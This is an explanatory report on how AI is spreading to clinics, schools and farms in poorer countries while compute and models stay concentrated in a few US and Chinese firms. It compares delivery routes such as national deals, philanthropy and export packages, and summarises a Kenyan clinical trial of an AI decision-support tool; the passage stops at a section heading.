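# Spreading AI widely without concentrating power over it

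## What it means to spread AI, and where control of it is concentrated

The diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) is the spread of its use across people, firms, public services and countries. Concentration means that a few companies or states hold most of the capability, infrastructure or decision-making power in AI. The two now occur together, since people in nearly 150 countries use AI while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it (GZERO Media, *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*, 2026). Governments, charities and companies are now bringing AI into clinics, schools, farms and public offices in poorer countries, mostly on models, chips and cloud services controlled by a few US and Chinese firms.

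Suppose a foreign company offers a health ministry a free AI assistant for nurses. When a nurse types a question about a feverish child into a phone, the company's servers abroad process it and return an answer within seconds. The ministry needs no computers of its own and could reach every clinic with a phone signal within months. But it receives no copy of the system and no promise about the price after the free period, and it cannot keep the service running if the company or the company's government decides to stop it.

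The answers come from a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. The company sets those numbers through training, in which it runs large amounts of text and images through the program and adjusts the numbers until the output fits. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference, and it happens every time a nurse asks something. The developer pays for training up front, while the cost of inference recurs for as long as the service lasts. A country can therefore use AI without training a model, but it needs somewhere to run one.

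The company in this example is offering API access, which means the ministry uses the model over the internet while it runs on the company's computers. Customers usually pay by the amount of text processed. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The ministry could put such a model on its own server, and nobody could take the copy back.

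### The AI stack

A chatbot depends on several layers of industry, together called the AI stack. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* identifies five layers and illustrates them from the top down with the example of a maize farmer in Brazil who sends a chatbot a photograph of a diseased plant.

The farmer sees only the application, which names the disease, writes a reply and can order the chemical to treat it. The application uses a model, most likely a foundation model, which is a general model that developers build many different products on. The model learned from data, in this case probably pictures of crops, soil records and weather patterns, some public and some privately owned. Training and inference take place in data centres. These may be in another country, and the farmer's question reaches them by undersea cable. Many developers rent this capacity from a cloud company.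 The data centres run on chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), along with memory, networking and cooling equipment. The computing power that the data centres and chips supply is usually called compute.

The people who helped produce one such answer may live on three continents. The application's developers could be in India and the model's developers in the United States. An American firm probably designed the chips, and a Taiwanese firm made them using Dutch machines and Chinese minerals.

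The application layer has the most room for newcomers. The number of AI projects on the software platform GitHub rose from about 150 in 2011 to more than 206,000 in 2025. In the World Bank's comparison, India had more AI activity on GitHub than any rich country except the United States. Models also have a fair number of suppliers. At least 94 companies developed more than 250 foundation models between 2018 and 2024, and over half of those models have some form of open licence. Far fewer companies can afford to build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time.

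The lower layers offer almost no choice of supplier. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to project the circuit patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines, which cost at least $220 million each. A layer with so few suppliers is a choke point, because whoever controls them can deny access to others.

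Five layers are a simplification. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) uses 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to chip packaging, and compares them with 117 policy and regulatory documents, most of them national. A third of the elements appear in none of the documents, while a third of all references concern four elements: public subsidy, standards bodies, rules on where data is stored, and national datasets. Governments write about what they can see in the finished product and overlook the materials, packaging and networking hardware that make it usable.

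Some AI needs very little of this. A small team with a laptop, open-source software and local data can often build a predictive system, such as one that forecasts a harvest or flags a suspicious payment. Generative AI, which writes text and makes images, generally requires the full stack, and the nurses' assistant is generative.

### Use, development, benefits and a say in decisions

AI companies often describe their work as "democratising" the technology. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four aims behind the word: wider use, wider participation in development, wider distribution of profits, and a wider say in governance, meaning decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be built and used. The paper is conceptual rather than empirical, but its distinctions are useful because each aim calls for different means.

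Low prices and simple interfaces help more people use AI. Sharing model weights, lending out compute and teaching people to program help more people develop it. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year building BLOOM, a language model for 46 languages, with French government funding. Spreading the profits requires redistributing them in some way, such as through taxes or a "windfall clause" that would bind a company to give away part of any extraordinarily large earnings. To spread governance, Seger and colleagues suggest legislation, international bodies with many kinds of member, and assemblies of citizens chosen by lot.

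A country benefits from an AI tool that helps patients recover sooner or officials learn a skill, even if it earns no profit from it. These benefits depend on the tool working, which only trials can establish.

Suppose the minister accepts the offer and, two years later, every nurse in the country uses the assistant. Use has spread about as far as it can, but development has not, because engineers abroad still decide what the model learns and the ministry can neither inspect nor change it. When the free period ends, the fees will go abroad, and nobody will know whether patients are better off until someone runs a trial. The company alone decides which medical questions the assistant refuses, which languages it handles well and when an old version is withdrawn.

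The benefits of AI can also spread without wide use. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs, which a malicious user could use to design poisons. A few approved researchers could use it under controls, and the resulting medicines could still reach everyone. The aims can also conflict, because giving the people affected by a system more say over it will reduce its use if they prefer to restrict it. Seger and colleagues therefore rank governance above the other three aims, and they suggest the term "broad accessibility" for those who only mean "available to everyone".

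Governance is the hardest of the four to quantify. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the United States and the European Union lead in shaping regulation, and that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu in practice set standards that other countries have to accept. About 13 African countries had published AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. These documents guide domestic policy but give governments no say in what foreign developers do with their models.

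### Where the compute, models, money and users are

The other three can be counted, though the counts are easy to confuse. The main source on compute is the research group Epoch AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips are located, and the group estimates who owns them from company disclosures and analysts' figures. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* compares countries by income.

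| Measure | Figure | What it does not show | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by country, since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% | Who owns the chips | Epoch AI |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | Five US companies 71% | Where the chips stand and who rents them | Epoch AI |
| Number of data centres | United States 5,427, over ten times any other country | Their size, or whether they hold AI chips | Stanford HAI |
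| Capacity of co-location data centres (those that rent out space), June 2025 | High-income countries 77%, upper-middle 18%, lower-middle 5%, low-income under 0.1% | Centres that companies build for themselves | World Bank |
| Notable AI models | High-income countries 87% | How many people use each model | World Bank |
| Venture capital funding | High-income countries 91% | What large companies spend from their own funds | World Bank |
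| Visits to ChatGPT, mid-2025 | Middle-income countries over 40% | Use of other assistants, or use per person | World Bank |

The 72% and the 71% measure different things. The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, whose combined share was 63% in early 2024, and American cloud companies fairly often build abroad. The companies that own the chips are also not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the compute on which they train and run their models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts those chips as belonging to the cloud companies. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Google and Meta, for instance, use a good deal of theirs to choose advertisements and posts.

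China's share is the least certain figure. An older Epoch AI count of GPU clusters, from May 2025, put it at 15%. The ownership estimates leave out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's median guess is that these amounted to 660,000 "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all China's compute. An H100-equivalent expresses a chip's peak speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's, so it measures theoretical capacity. Estimates also go out of date quickly, because world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that pace, the stock of a year ago is less than a third of today's.

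The number of data centres is a poor measure of AI capacity, and even a list of the largest AI data centres leaves out most of the compute. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large ones were open or under construction in July 2026, and that together they equalled about 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. China had three of the top 60. University of Oxford researchers, cited by the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU) in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, found that only 32 countries host data centres with the compute for advanced AI development. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of GPUs in public clouds that divides the world into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert" with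 no meaningful capacity.

A data centre may be controlled from abroad, because its operator can be headquartered in another country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examines this problem in a review of 775 data centres outside the United States. Liu and Turobov distinguish between where companies are headquartered and where production takes place across the supply chain's 137 elements. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four are produced in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov add that having a head office or factory in a country does not prove that its government has control.

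The World Bank doesn't class China as a high-income country, so most of the 13% of notable models from outside the high-income group are probably Chinese, and the share from all other developing countries is smaller than the table suggests. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it was state of the art on release, has over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, or is of similar historical importance.

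The scale and concentration of investment explain why these shares change slowly. *Global AI* (Yadav, 2026) reports that corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025, more than double the year before, and that most of it went to economies that already dominated research and hardware. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. According to the World Bank, a similar estimate for five American firms exceeds Argentina's gross domestic product and is about 1.8 times South Africa's.

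Yadav places the largest and fastest-growing groups of users of frontier systems in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and neighbouring markets. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam generate the most ChatGPT traffic among middle-income countries. These countries are populous, but use per person is still far lower than in rich ones. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in May 2025 internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT about three times as often as those in upper-middle-income countries, eight times as often as those in lower-middle-income countries, and nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. In most of sub-Saharan Africa, less than a tenth of working-age people use AI. Yadav sees the South's number of users as a source of leverage that is "substantial but largely unrealised". So far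 this leverage is only potential, because individual users of a free service do not bargain as a group.

### How to tell how dependent a country is

Nearly every country depends on foreign suppliers for some part of the AI stack. Even the United States relies on a Taiwanese firm to make its best chips. AI sovereignty is a state's ability to decide how people use AI on its territory and to keep it running if a foreign supplier withdraws. Given this dependence, sovereignty is a matter of degree. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. An official can place a country on that range by asking how many substitutes exist for a given supplier, how long switching would take, and what would fail in the meantime.

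There are many substitutes for the nurses' assistant because many companies sell capable models. Prices have also fallen. According to the World Bank, processing a million tokens (the fragments into which a model divides text) at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. But suppliers can't replace one another in every emergency. An order from Washington, for example, could cut off three American suppliers at once.

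How long a switch takes depends on the switching cost, which is whatever a user must spend or lose to change suppliers. The ministry would have to connect a new model to its patient records, test it again in local languages and retrain its staff. Lock-in occurs when such costs are high enough to keep a user with a supplier it would otherwise leave. The World Bank sees this risk in companies that own several layers of the stack. They can sell a rural clinic a complete package that is cheaper and simpler than anything the clinic could assemble itself, but the clinic may later find it hard to switch.

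The harm in the meantime depends on how the clinic has relied on the assistant. If a nurse used it only for second opinions, losing it is an inconvenience, but if the ministry cut training or posts because the assistant was there, patients lose care.

A supplier with many competitors can sometimes cut off a user faster than a monopolist can. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, but if it stopped shipping them tomorrow, every chip already in a data centre would keep working. Many companies sell API access, but a ministry whose account is closed loses its AI assistant immediately. In the short run, the ministry is more at risk from its API provider than from ASML, although ASML is much harder to replace.

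### Two claims to test

Some dependence may be worth accepting. Mahler and colleagues observe that compute trades easily across borders, so a poor country can use AI without its own data centres. The World Bank warns against overrating geopolitics as an obstacle, because a lack of electricity, phones, training and local data may hold many countries back more. A minister who turns down the free assistant to protect sovereignty may leave the nurses without one.

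The argument that the bargain is a bad one depends partly on the claim that wider use strengthens those who control the AI stack. This is true if new users in Lagos or Jakarta bring the leading companies revenue, data or lock-in that rivals cannot match, but not if people adopt cheap competing models instead and the leaders' position stays the same or weakens. The present concentration does not prove the claim either way, because it arose largely from capital, talent and early investment in the richest markets.

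The further claim is that other ways of spreading AI can avoid this with acceptable drawbacks. These include open-weight models on local machines, publicly owned computing, contracts that let buyers change supplier, and international agreements. Each needs checking layer by layer. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded open-weight model, for example, but it still has to run on somebody's chips, and at national scale often on rented servers. The drawbacks to count include worse answers and the time that patients, pupils and farmers spend waiting, as well as money. The first claim could be true and this one false, since wider use might entrench the leading companies while every alternative does more harm than the entrenchment.

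## How AI is delivered to clinics, schools and farms

A nurse in a rural clinic could get an AI assistant in at least five ways. The nurse could open a free account on a personal phone. The health ministry could sign an agreement with the company behind the assistant, or a charity could pay for it. A foreign government could help sell it in a package with chips and data centres. Or a local firm could write a medical application that sends questions to a foreign company's model.

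These five routes may look alike on a nurse's screen, and the same model may produce the answer in each. They differ in who pays, who runs the servers, who holds the data, what the adopter can change, and what happens when the offer ends. The routes also overlap. For example, a US export programme backs OpenAI's agreement with Chile, and OpenAI is also the Gates Foundation's partner in Rwandan clinics.

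### Free and discounted accounts

The simplest route is for people to sign up themselves, without a decision by a government or an employer. A teacher can open a free chatbot account with an email address, and the company pays for inference. Free versions usually limit the number of questions or reserve the strongest models for subscribers. Companies also give away their paid versions for a limited time. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI began to offer users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest subscription. A government can also arrange free access for a whole population. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, another paid version.

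The company that provides a consumer AI service is responsible for all the servers, and its contract is usually with the individual user. When a nurse types a patient's symptoms into a personal account, the text therefore goes to a company with which the clinic has no agreement, and the clinic may never learn of it. Consumer terms commonly allow the company to train its models on conversations unless the user opts out, whereas contracts for schools and businesses usually rule this out. If school staff use private accounts, the head teacher has no way to check whether they have opted out.

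Users can give the chatbot standing instructions, upload a document or switch language, but they can't change the model. When a promotion ends, they can pay, go back to the limited version or stop using the chatbot. The clinic was never the customer, so it has no notice period to rely on.

### National agreements with a company

OpenAI makes national agreements with governments through OpenAI for Countries, a programme it launched in May 2025 for states that want to build on what it called "democratic AI rails" (OpenAI, 2025). It planned to begin with ten projects, including data centres and versions of its products for local languages. OpenAI and the participating governments would both fund the projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*.

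The deals under this name have little in common. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the first, a large data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates with the Emirati firm G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The Singapore deal centres on a laboratory for applied AI. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million when it signed a memorandum with the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) presents that deal as support for Singapore's national AI strategy.

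OpenAI for Chile, which the company announced on 17 November 2026, contains much less. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a three-page memorandum. The newspaper El Mercurio obtained the document, and the newspaper's report appears in Grupo de Diarios América's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026). The two sides will explore the use of ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT Edu, the coding agent Codex, and products for cybersecurity and health. They will also consider training for civil servants, support for start-ups and help with the science ministry's own technology. The memorandum mentions opportunities in health, education and research, so its scope extends beyond the science ministry's own work.

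The memorandum includes no investment, no minimum purchase and no infrastructure in Chile, and Constantin describes it as a non-binding pact whose details will come later. A joint team will set goals and draft a first work plan, and OpenAI's representatives will meet with the ministry every month. The first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay for any specific projects they decide to develop, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). Those projects would presumably run on computers that OpenAI rents abroad, unless a later contract provides otherwise.

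Most of the argument in Chile has been about data. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) explains that the memorandum does not authorise OpenAI to use state databases and leaves the rules on data processing and security to future contracts. Claudia López, a researcher interviewed by Cooperativa, warned that those contracts could concentrate citizens' information in a single supplier. The memorandum also contains a confidentiality provision. El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026) reports that opposition politicians have gone to the comptroller, the office that checks the legality of government acts, and want explanations about personal data and public money.

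Others in Chile welcomed the deal. Patricio Cofré of the consultancy EY expects that training officials will lead to simpler procedures and better service, provided there are clear rules on data and measurable results. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates asked whether the country wants to depend on OpenAI at all. Both men are talking about contracts that do not exist yet. If the memorandum lapsed now, Chile would lose some free training and a monthly meeting, but no public service would stop. The first paid contract will matter far more because it will have to set the price and the rules for handling data, and it should also set out how either side can leave. By then, some of the officials who negotiate it may already use OpenAI's products every day.

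An agreement about schools can reach many more people at once. In December 2025, xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, announced that it would work with El Salvador's government to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools within two years, as a tutor for over a million pupils. Unlike people who open a free account, these pupils don't choose their tutor, so the education ministry has to decide for them which records of a child's questions and mistakes the company may keep, who can correct a wrong lesson, and what teachers will use if the tutor becomes unavailable mid-year.

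### Philanthropic partnerships

When a foundation pays for AI tools, the ministry avoids the cost for as long as the grant lasts. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI plan to use their $50 million partnership, Horizon 1000, to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and surrounding communities by 2028, starting with a pilot in Rwanda. The tools are meant to help health workers with diagnosis and to help run the health system, for instance by showing where resources are most needed. Rwanda's New Times adds that the tools should support health workers, not replace them (*What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?*, allAfrica, 2026). If the whole budget went to the clinics, each would receive $50,000 worth of software, equipment, training and support.

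The newspaper's account doesn't cover where the servers are, who keeps patients' data or whether a clinic could use another company's model. OpenAI is the partner, so its models are the obvious default. The foundation has also pledged up to $7.5 million over three years to the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which it set up with the government to help AI projects grow in Rwanda and elsewhere in Africa. Local developers with such support could in principle choose their own supplier.

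The foundation's $200 million partnership with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dates from May 2026. Part of that sum is in usage credits, which are prepaid allowances for running a company's models. A clinic could spend a cash grant on nurses, phones or a rival's model, but it can spend Claude credits only on Claude. The $200 million total therefore overstates how much money recipients can spend as they choose. When the credits run out, the service stops unless someone pays the going price.

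In September 2026 the foundation announced a much larger sum, at least $1 billion over two years. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) gives the approximate split:

| Sector | Share | Amount, if the total is $1 billion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 40% | $400 million | AI tutors and tools for teachers |
| Health | 40% | $400 million | Diagnosis, support for frontline health workers, maternal and newborn care, new drugs and vaccines |
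| Agriculture | 10% | $100 million | Advice to smallholders on their own soil, weather and crops |
| Digital foundations | 10% | $100 million | Datasets in languages that AI tools handle badly |

Not all of this money will reach schools and clinics in poorer countries. The education share also covers classrooms in the United States, and part of the health share will go to laboratories. At $500 million a year, the commitment equals about 6% of the more than $8 billion in support that the foundation gave in 2024. Mark Suzman, its chief executive, expects the figure to grow, but he told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that efficiencies from AI can't make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

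In the announcement, the foundation calls for "countries and communities deciding how data is managed and protected", which is the closest it comes to publishing a term on data. This is a principle for the field, and the foundation does not present it as a condition of its grants. In the announcement, it does not require the use of open-weight models or promise that recipients can choose or change their supplier, but it does call on technology companies to help make access affordable.

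Foundations and development banks could attach such conditions, because the projects need their money. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) apply this argument to independent evaluation in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*. They counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over the past decade, and found no major funder that makes independent evaluation a condition of its grants or loans. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits, so it would gain from such a requirement.

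Two audits by Eticas suggest that a funder can influence whether an audit is published. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an audit of Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will get worse, and published it with Eticas in 2021. Eticas also audited a Latin American government's system for scoring the welfare risk of 3.9 million children, but nobody has released the report it delivered in March 2020. Grant agreements therefore need to include a right to publish evaluations as well as a duty to carry them out. Such conditions look workable, since Eticas first carried out an ethics screening of AI projects during the pandemic and the bank then adopted it as a permanent internal tool.

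### State-backed export packages

The United States promotes AI abroad through a programme that President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to set up. In April 2026 the department invited companies to form consortia and propose complete packages of American technology. According to the department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026), each package had to include hardware, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications for particular sectors or tasks. Applicants also had to name their target markets and explain how the proposal serves US national interests.

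Companies submitted 78 applications by the summer (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). The Commerce Department has since chosen 33 consortia, and the software company Salesforce is among them (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). From 30 November, companies could apply for support with specific export opportunities, the Chinese news agency 财联社 reported (*美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*, 2026).

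The American AI Exports Program is now called the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". The department also uses the new label for the centre it plans as the main national gateway for these exports, as shown in the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The department now applies the term to deals for ordinary AI chips, so "SI" does not denote a more powerful kind of system.

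A consortium that wins a place may receive diplomatic support, publicity at official events, priority in export-control matters and easier access to federal finance. These benefits go to the seller, and the foreign buyer still has to pay, although federal finance may make borrowing easier.

The export programme's support can be light, as in Chile. OpenAI lists the programme as a supporter of its Chilean partnership and describes itself as one of the programme's anchor partners. But Chile has not agreed to buy any chips that would need an export licence, or anything else that Washington could finance, so the help is probably limited to diplomacy and publicity. Chile also signed about two weeks before companies could apply for help with specific export opportunities.

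In the April announcement, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, spoke of sharing "a trusted, sovereign AI stack". But the department's summary of what a package must contain does not guarantee that a buyer could keep the system running without its supplier, or give buyers a right to replace one layer with another country's product. Such a right would not fit the programme's aim of selling American technology in every layer.

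Physical infrastructure also comes with conditions. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a separate agreement to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that US companies will operate. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) also refers to security rules on physical and remote access, and to "know your customer" rules, which require operators to establish who is using their chips. A US agency will monitor compliance for as long as the deal runs. Qatar will therefore host a lot of compute, but US companies will run most of it, and Qatar won't be free to rent out the rest to anyone it likes.

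China's Digital Silk Road is a broad label for many separate deals. It is the digital side of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Typically a Chinese state bank lends to a government, which hires a Chinese company such as Huawei to build a telephone network, a data centre or a system of public cameras. The loan and construction contracts, which set the price and conditions, are often confidential. Senegal used a Chinese loan for a national data centre, which Huawei helped to build and which opened in 2021. The president then told government bodies to move their data there from servers abroad.

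A data centre of this kind gives a government more control over where its data is kept than an account with an American company does, because the government owns the machines and can keep its records at home. But the government has to repay the loan even if the centre isn't useful, and it may need the original supplier for spare parts and repairs. The American programme is more explicit about AI, because every package must include models and applications, whereas many Digital Silk Road projects predate today's chatbots and provide the underlying networks and buildings.

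China, India and the Gulf states are also expanding their offers to poorer countries, as Dhanani (2026) describes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* for the Washington research institute CSIS. India's best-known export is its experience with digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems, such as identity or payments, that run under public rules and are open to many providers. For example, an institute in Bangalore developed MOSIP, an open-source identity system that governments can run and alter themselves. A clinic or farm application can use MOSIP to recognise a patient or a farmer, although MOSIP is not itself an AI service.

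The Gulf states mainly offer money and computing capacity. In November 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion initiative for AI projects in Africa. An African government that rents compute in the Gulf gains another supplier but may still depend on Washington. If the data centre's chips came with conditions like Qatar's, those conditions affect its customers too.

### Applications that local firms build on a foreign model

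Many nurses and farmers use AI through an application from a local firm or charity, which pays the model's developer for API access. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, built one such application, AI Consult. It sends a clinician's notes to an OpenAI model and displays a warning if the model finds a possible error.

A firm's farming service might work as follows. A maize grower sends a voice message in Swahili about a pest, and the firm's software turns it into text. The software searches the government's farming manuals for passages about the pest. It then sends the question and those passages to a model abroad and instructs it to answer only from the manuals. The model replies within seconds, and the firm converts the reply into speech.

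The firm chooses the manuals, writes the instructions, designs the interface and keeps the record of what farmers asked, possibly on rented foreign cloud servers. The model's developer receives the text of each question and can store or use it as far as the API contract allows. The farmer usually pays nothing, because a ministry, a donor or a seller of seed and fertiliser pays the firm.

The firm can also change the model without the farmer doing anything. It would need to adjust the model's instructions and test the new answers, but the manuals and the phone number stay the same. Switching is harder for a firm that has built its product around features only one developer offers. AI developers' programmes may influence which model a firm chooses early on. In Chile, for example, start-ups could receive technical advice and mentoring from OpenAI.

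A local application depends on both the developer of its model and the firm that provides the application. If the developer withdraws the model or raises its price, the firm has to switch to another. If the firm closes, perhaps because a grant has ended, the clinic loses the application even though the model is still on sale. A ministry can prepare for the firm's closure by securing its own copy of the records, instructions and code.

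### The routes side by side

Terms vary within each route, so the table gives either the usual arrangement or that of a named example. "Open" means that the parties have left the matter to a later contract or that the announcements cited above do not settle it.

| Route | Who pays | Who runs the servers | Who holds the data | What the adopting side can change | When the offer ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
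| Free or discounted account | The company or a government, later perhaps the user | The company | The company, under consumer terms | Personal settings and instructions | The user pays, accepts a limited version or leaves |
| National agreement (OpenAI for Chile) | First stage free, then public bodies pay for each project | Open, with no commitment to servers in Chile | Open | Goals and work plan, jointly with OpenAI | Free training and meetings stop; later contracts have their own terms |
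| Philanthropic partnership (Horizon 1000) | Gates Foundation and OpenAI | Open | Open | Open | A ministry or another donor pays, or the service stops |
| US export package | The buyer, perhaps with US federal finance | The consortium or the buyer, depending on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract and on US export conditions | Any hardware the buyer owns remains, but online services stop |
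| Digital Silk Road project | The buyer, often with a Chinese state loan | Often the buyer, with the supplier's support | Often the buyer, on servers at home | Depends on the contract and the equipment | The equipment remains, and so does any unpaid debt |
| Local application on a foreign model | A ministry, donor or business pays the firm, which pays the developer | The firm runs the application and the developer runs the model | The firm keeps the records and the developer receives each question | Instructions, reference material, interface and, after testing, the model | The firm moves to another model, or the application closes |

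## What trials in health, education and farming have found

How much patients, pupils and farmers gain from AI partly determines whether it is worth relying on a foreign supplier for it. The best way to measure those gains is a randomised trial, in which researchers decide by chance who gets an AI tool and compare them with those who don't. In the main trials so far, AI tools improved medical notes but did not clearly improve patients' recovery, and pupils scored higher on tests after a few weeks of lessons. Most of the randomised evidence on farmers concerns forecasts and phone messages that predate today's AI.

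### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

The most informative health trial tested AI Consult, the tool that Penda Health built on an OpenAI model, in Penda's 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, June 2026) describes the trial. The researchers came mainly from a Kenyan medical research programme, the University of Birmingham and the health charity PATH. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial.

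Patients at these clinics mostly see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. As a clinician fills in a patient's record, AI Consult sends the text, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model checks the text against instructions based on Kenyan guidelines and returns a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the clinician can ignore.

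The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients after three and 14 days, and a panel of family doctors judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used AI. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%).

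These raw figures slightly favour the clinicians without AI. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. Because that range includes no difference, the trial did not show that patients benefited.

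The probable reason for the change of direction is that the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others, while Pipeline accounted for 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to AI, such as sicker patients, the raw comparison mixes up the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

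| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,200 (2.7%) | 23 of 1,200 (1.9%) |

In the example, AI does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of the AI patients went to the clinic where treatment fails more often. In the real trial, the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement is weaker evidence because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them. The adjusted figure is still the better guide, but it is based on only 196 treatment failures.

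The trial was also too small to find a modest benefit. Its designers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The adjusted estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible. Deaths and hospital admissions are even rarer than treatment failure, and a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Reviewers found no link between the tool and any of the 33 serious events, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

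The notes improved much more clearly. The panel reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating were 74% higher with AI for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for completeness. Some of this improvement may be only in the wording, because clinicians could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record. The trial found no significant difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics, or in how clinicians handled malaria drugs, high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

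Clinicians also often didn't follow good advice. The panel examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert, and rated its output safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only a fifth of the cases and disregarded it in nearly a quarter. The panel judged the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it unjustified 72% of the time.

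Running the model cost an average of $0.04 per patient. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so using it across the whole network would cost about $40 a day. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, more than the model cost, apparently because clinicians chose cheaper drugs. But the researchers had not planned the antibiotic comparison, and the $0.04 excludes the electronic records, engineers and training that the tool depends on.

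### Why fewer errors did not mean healthier patients

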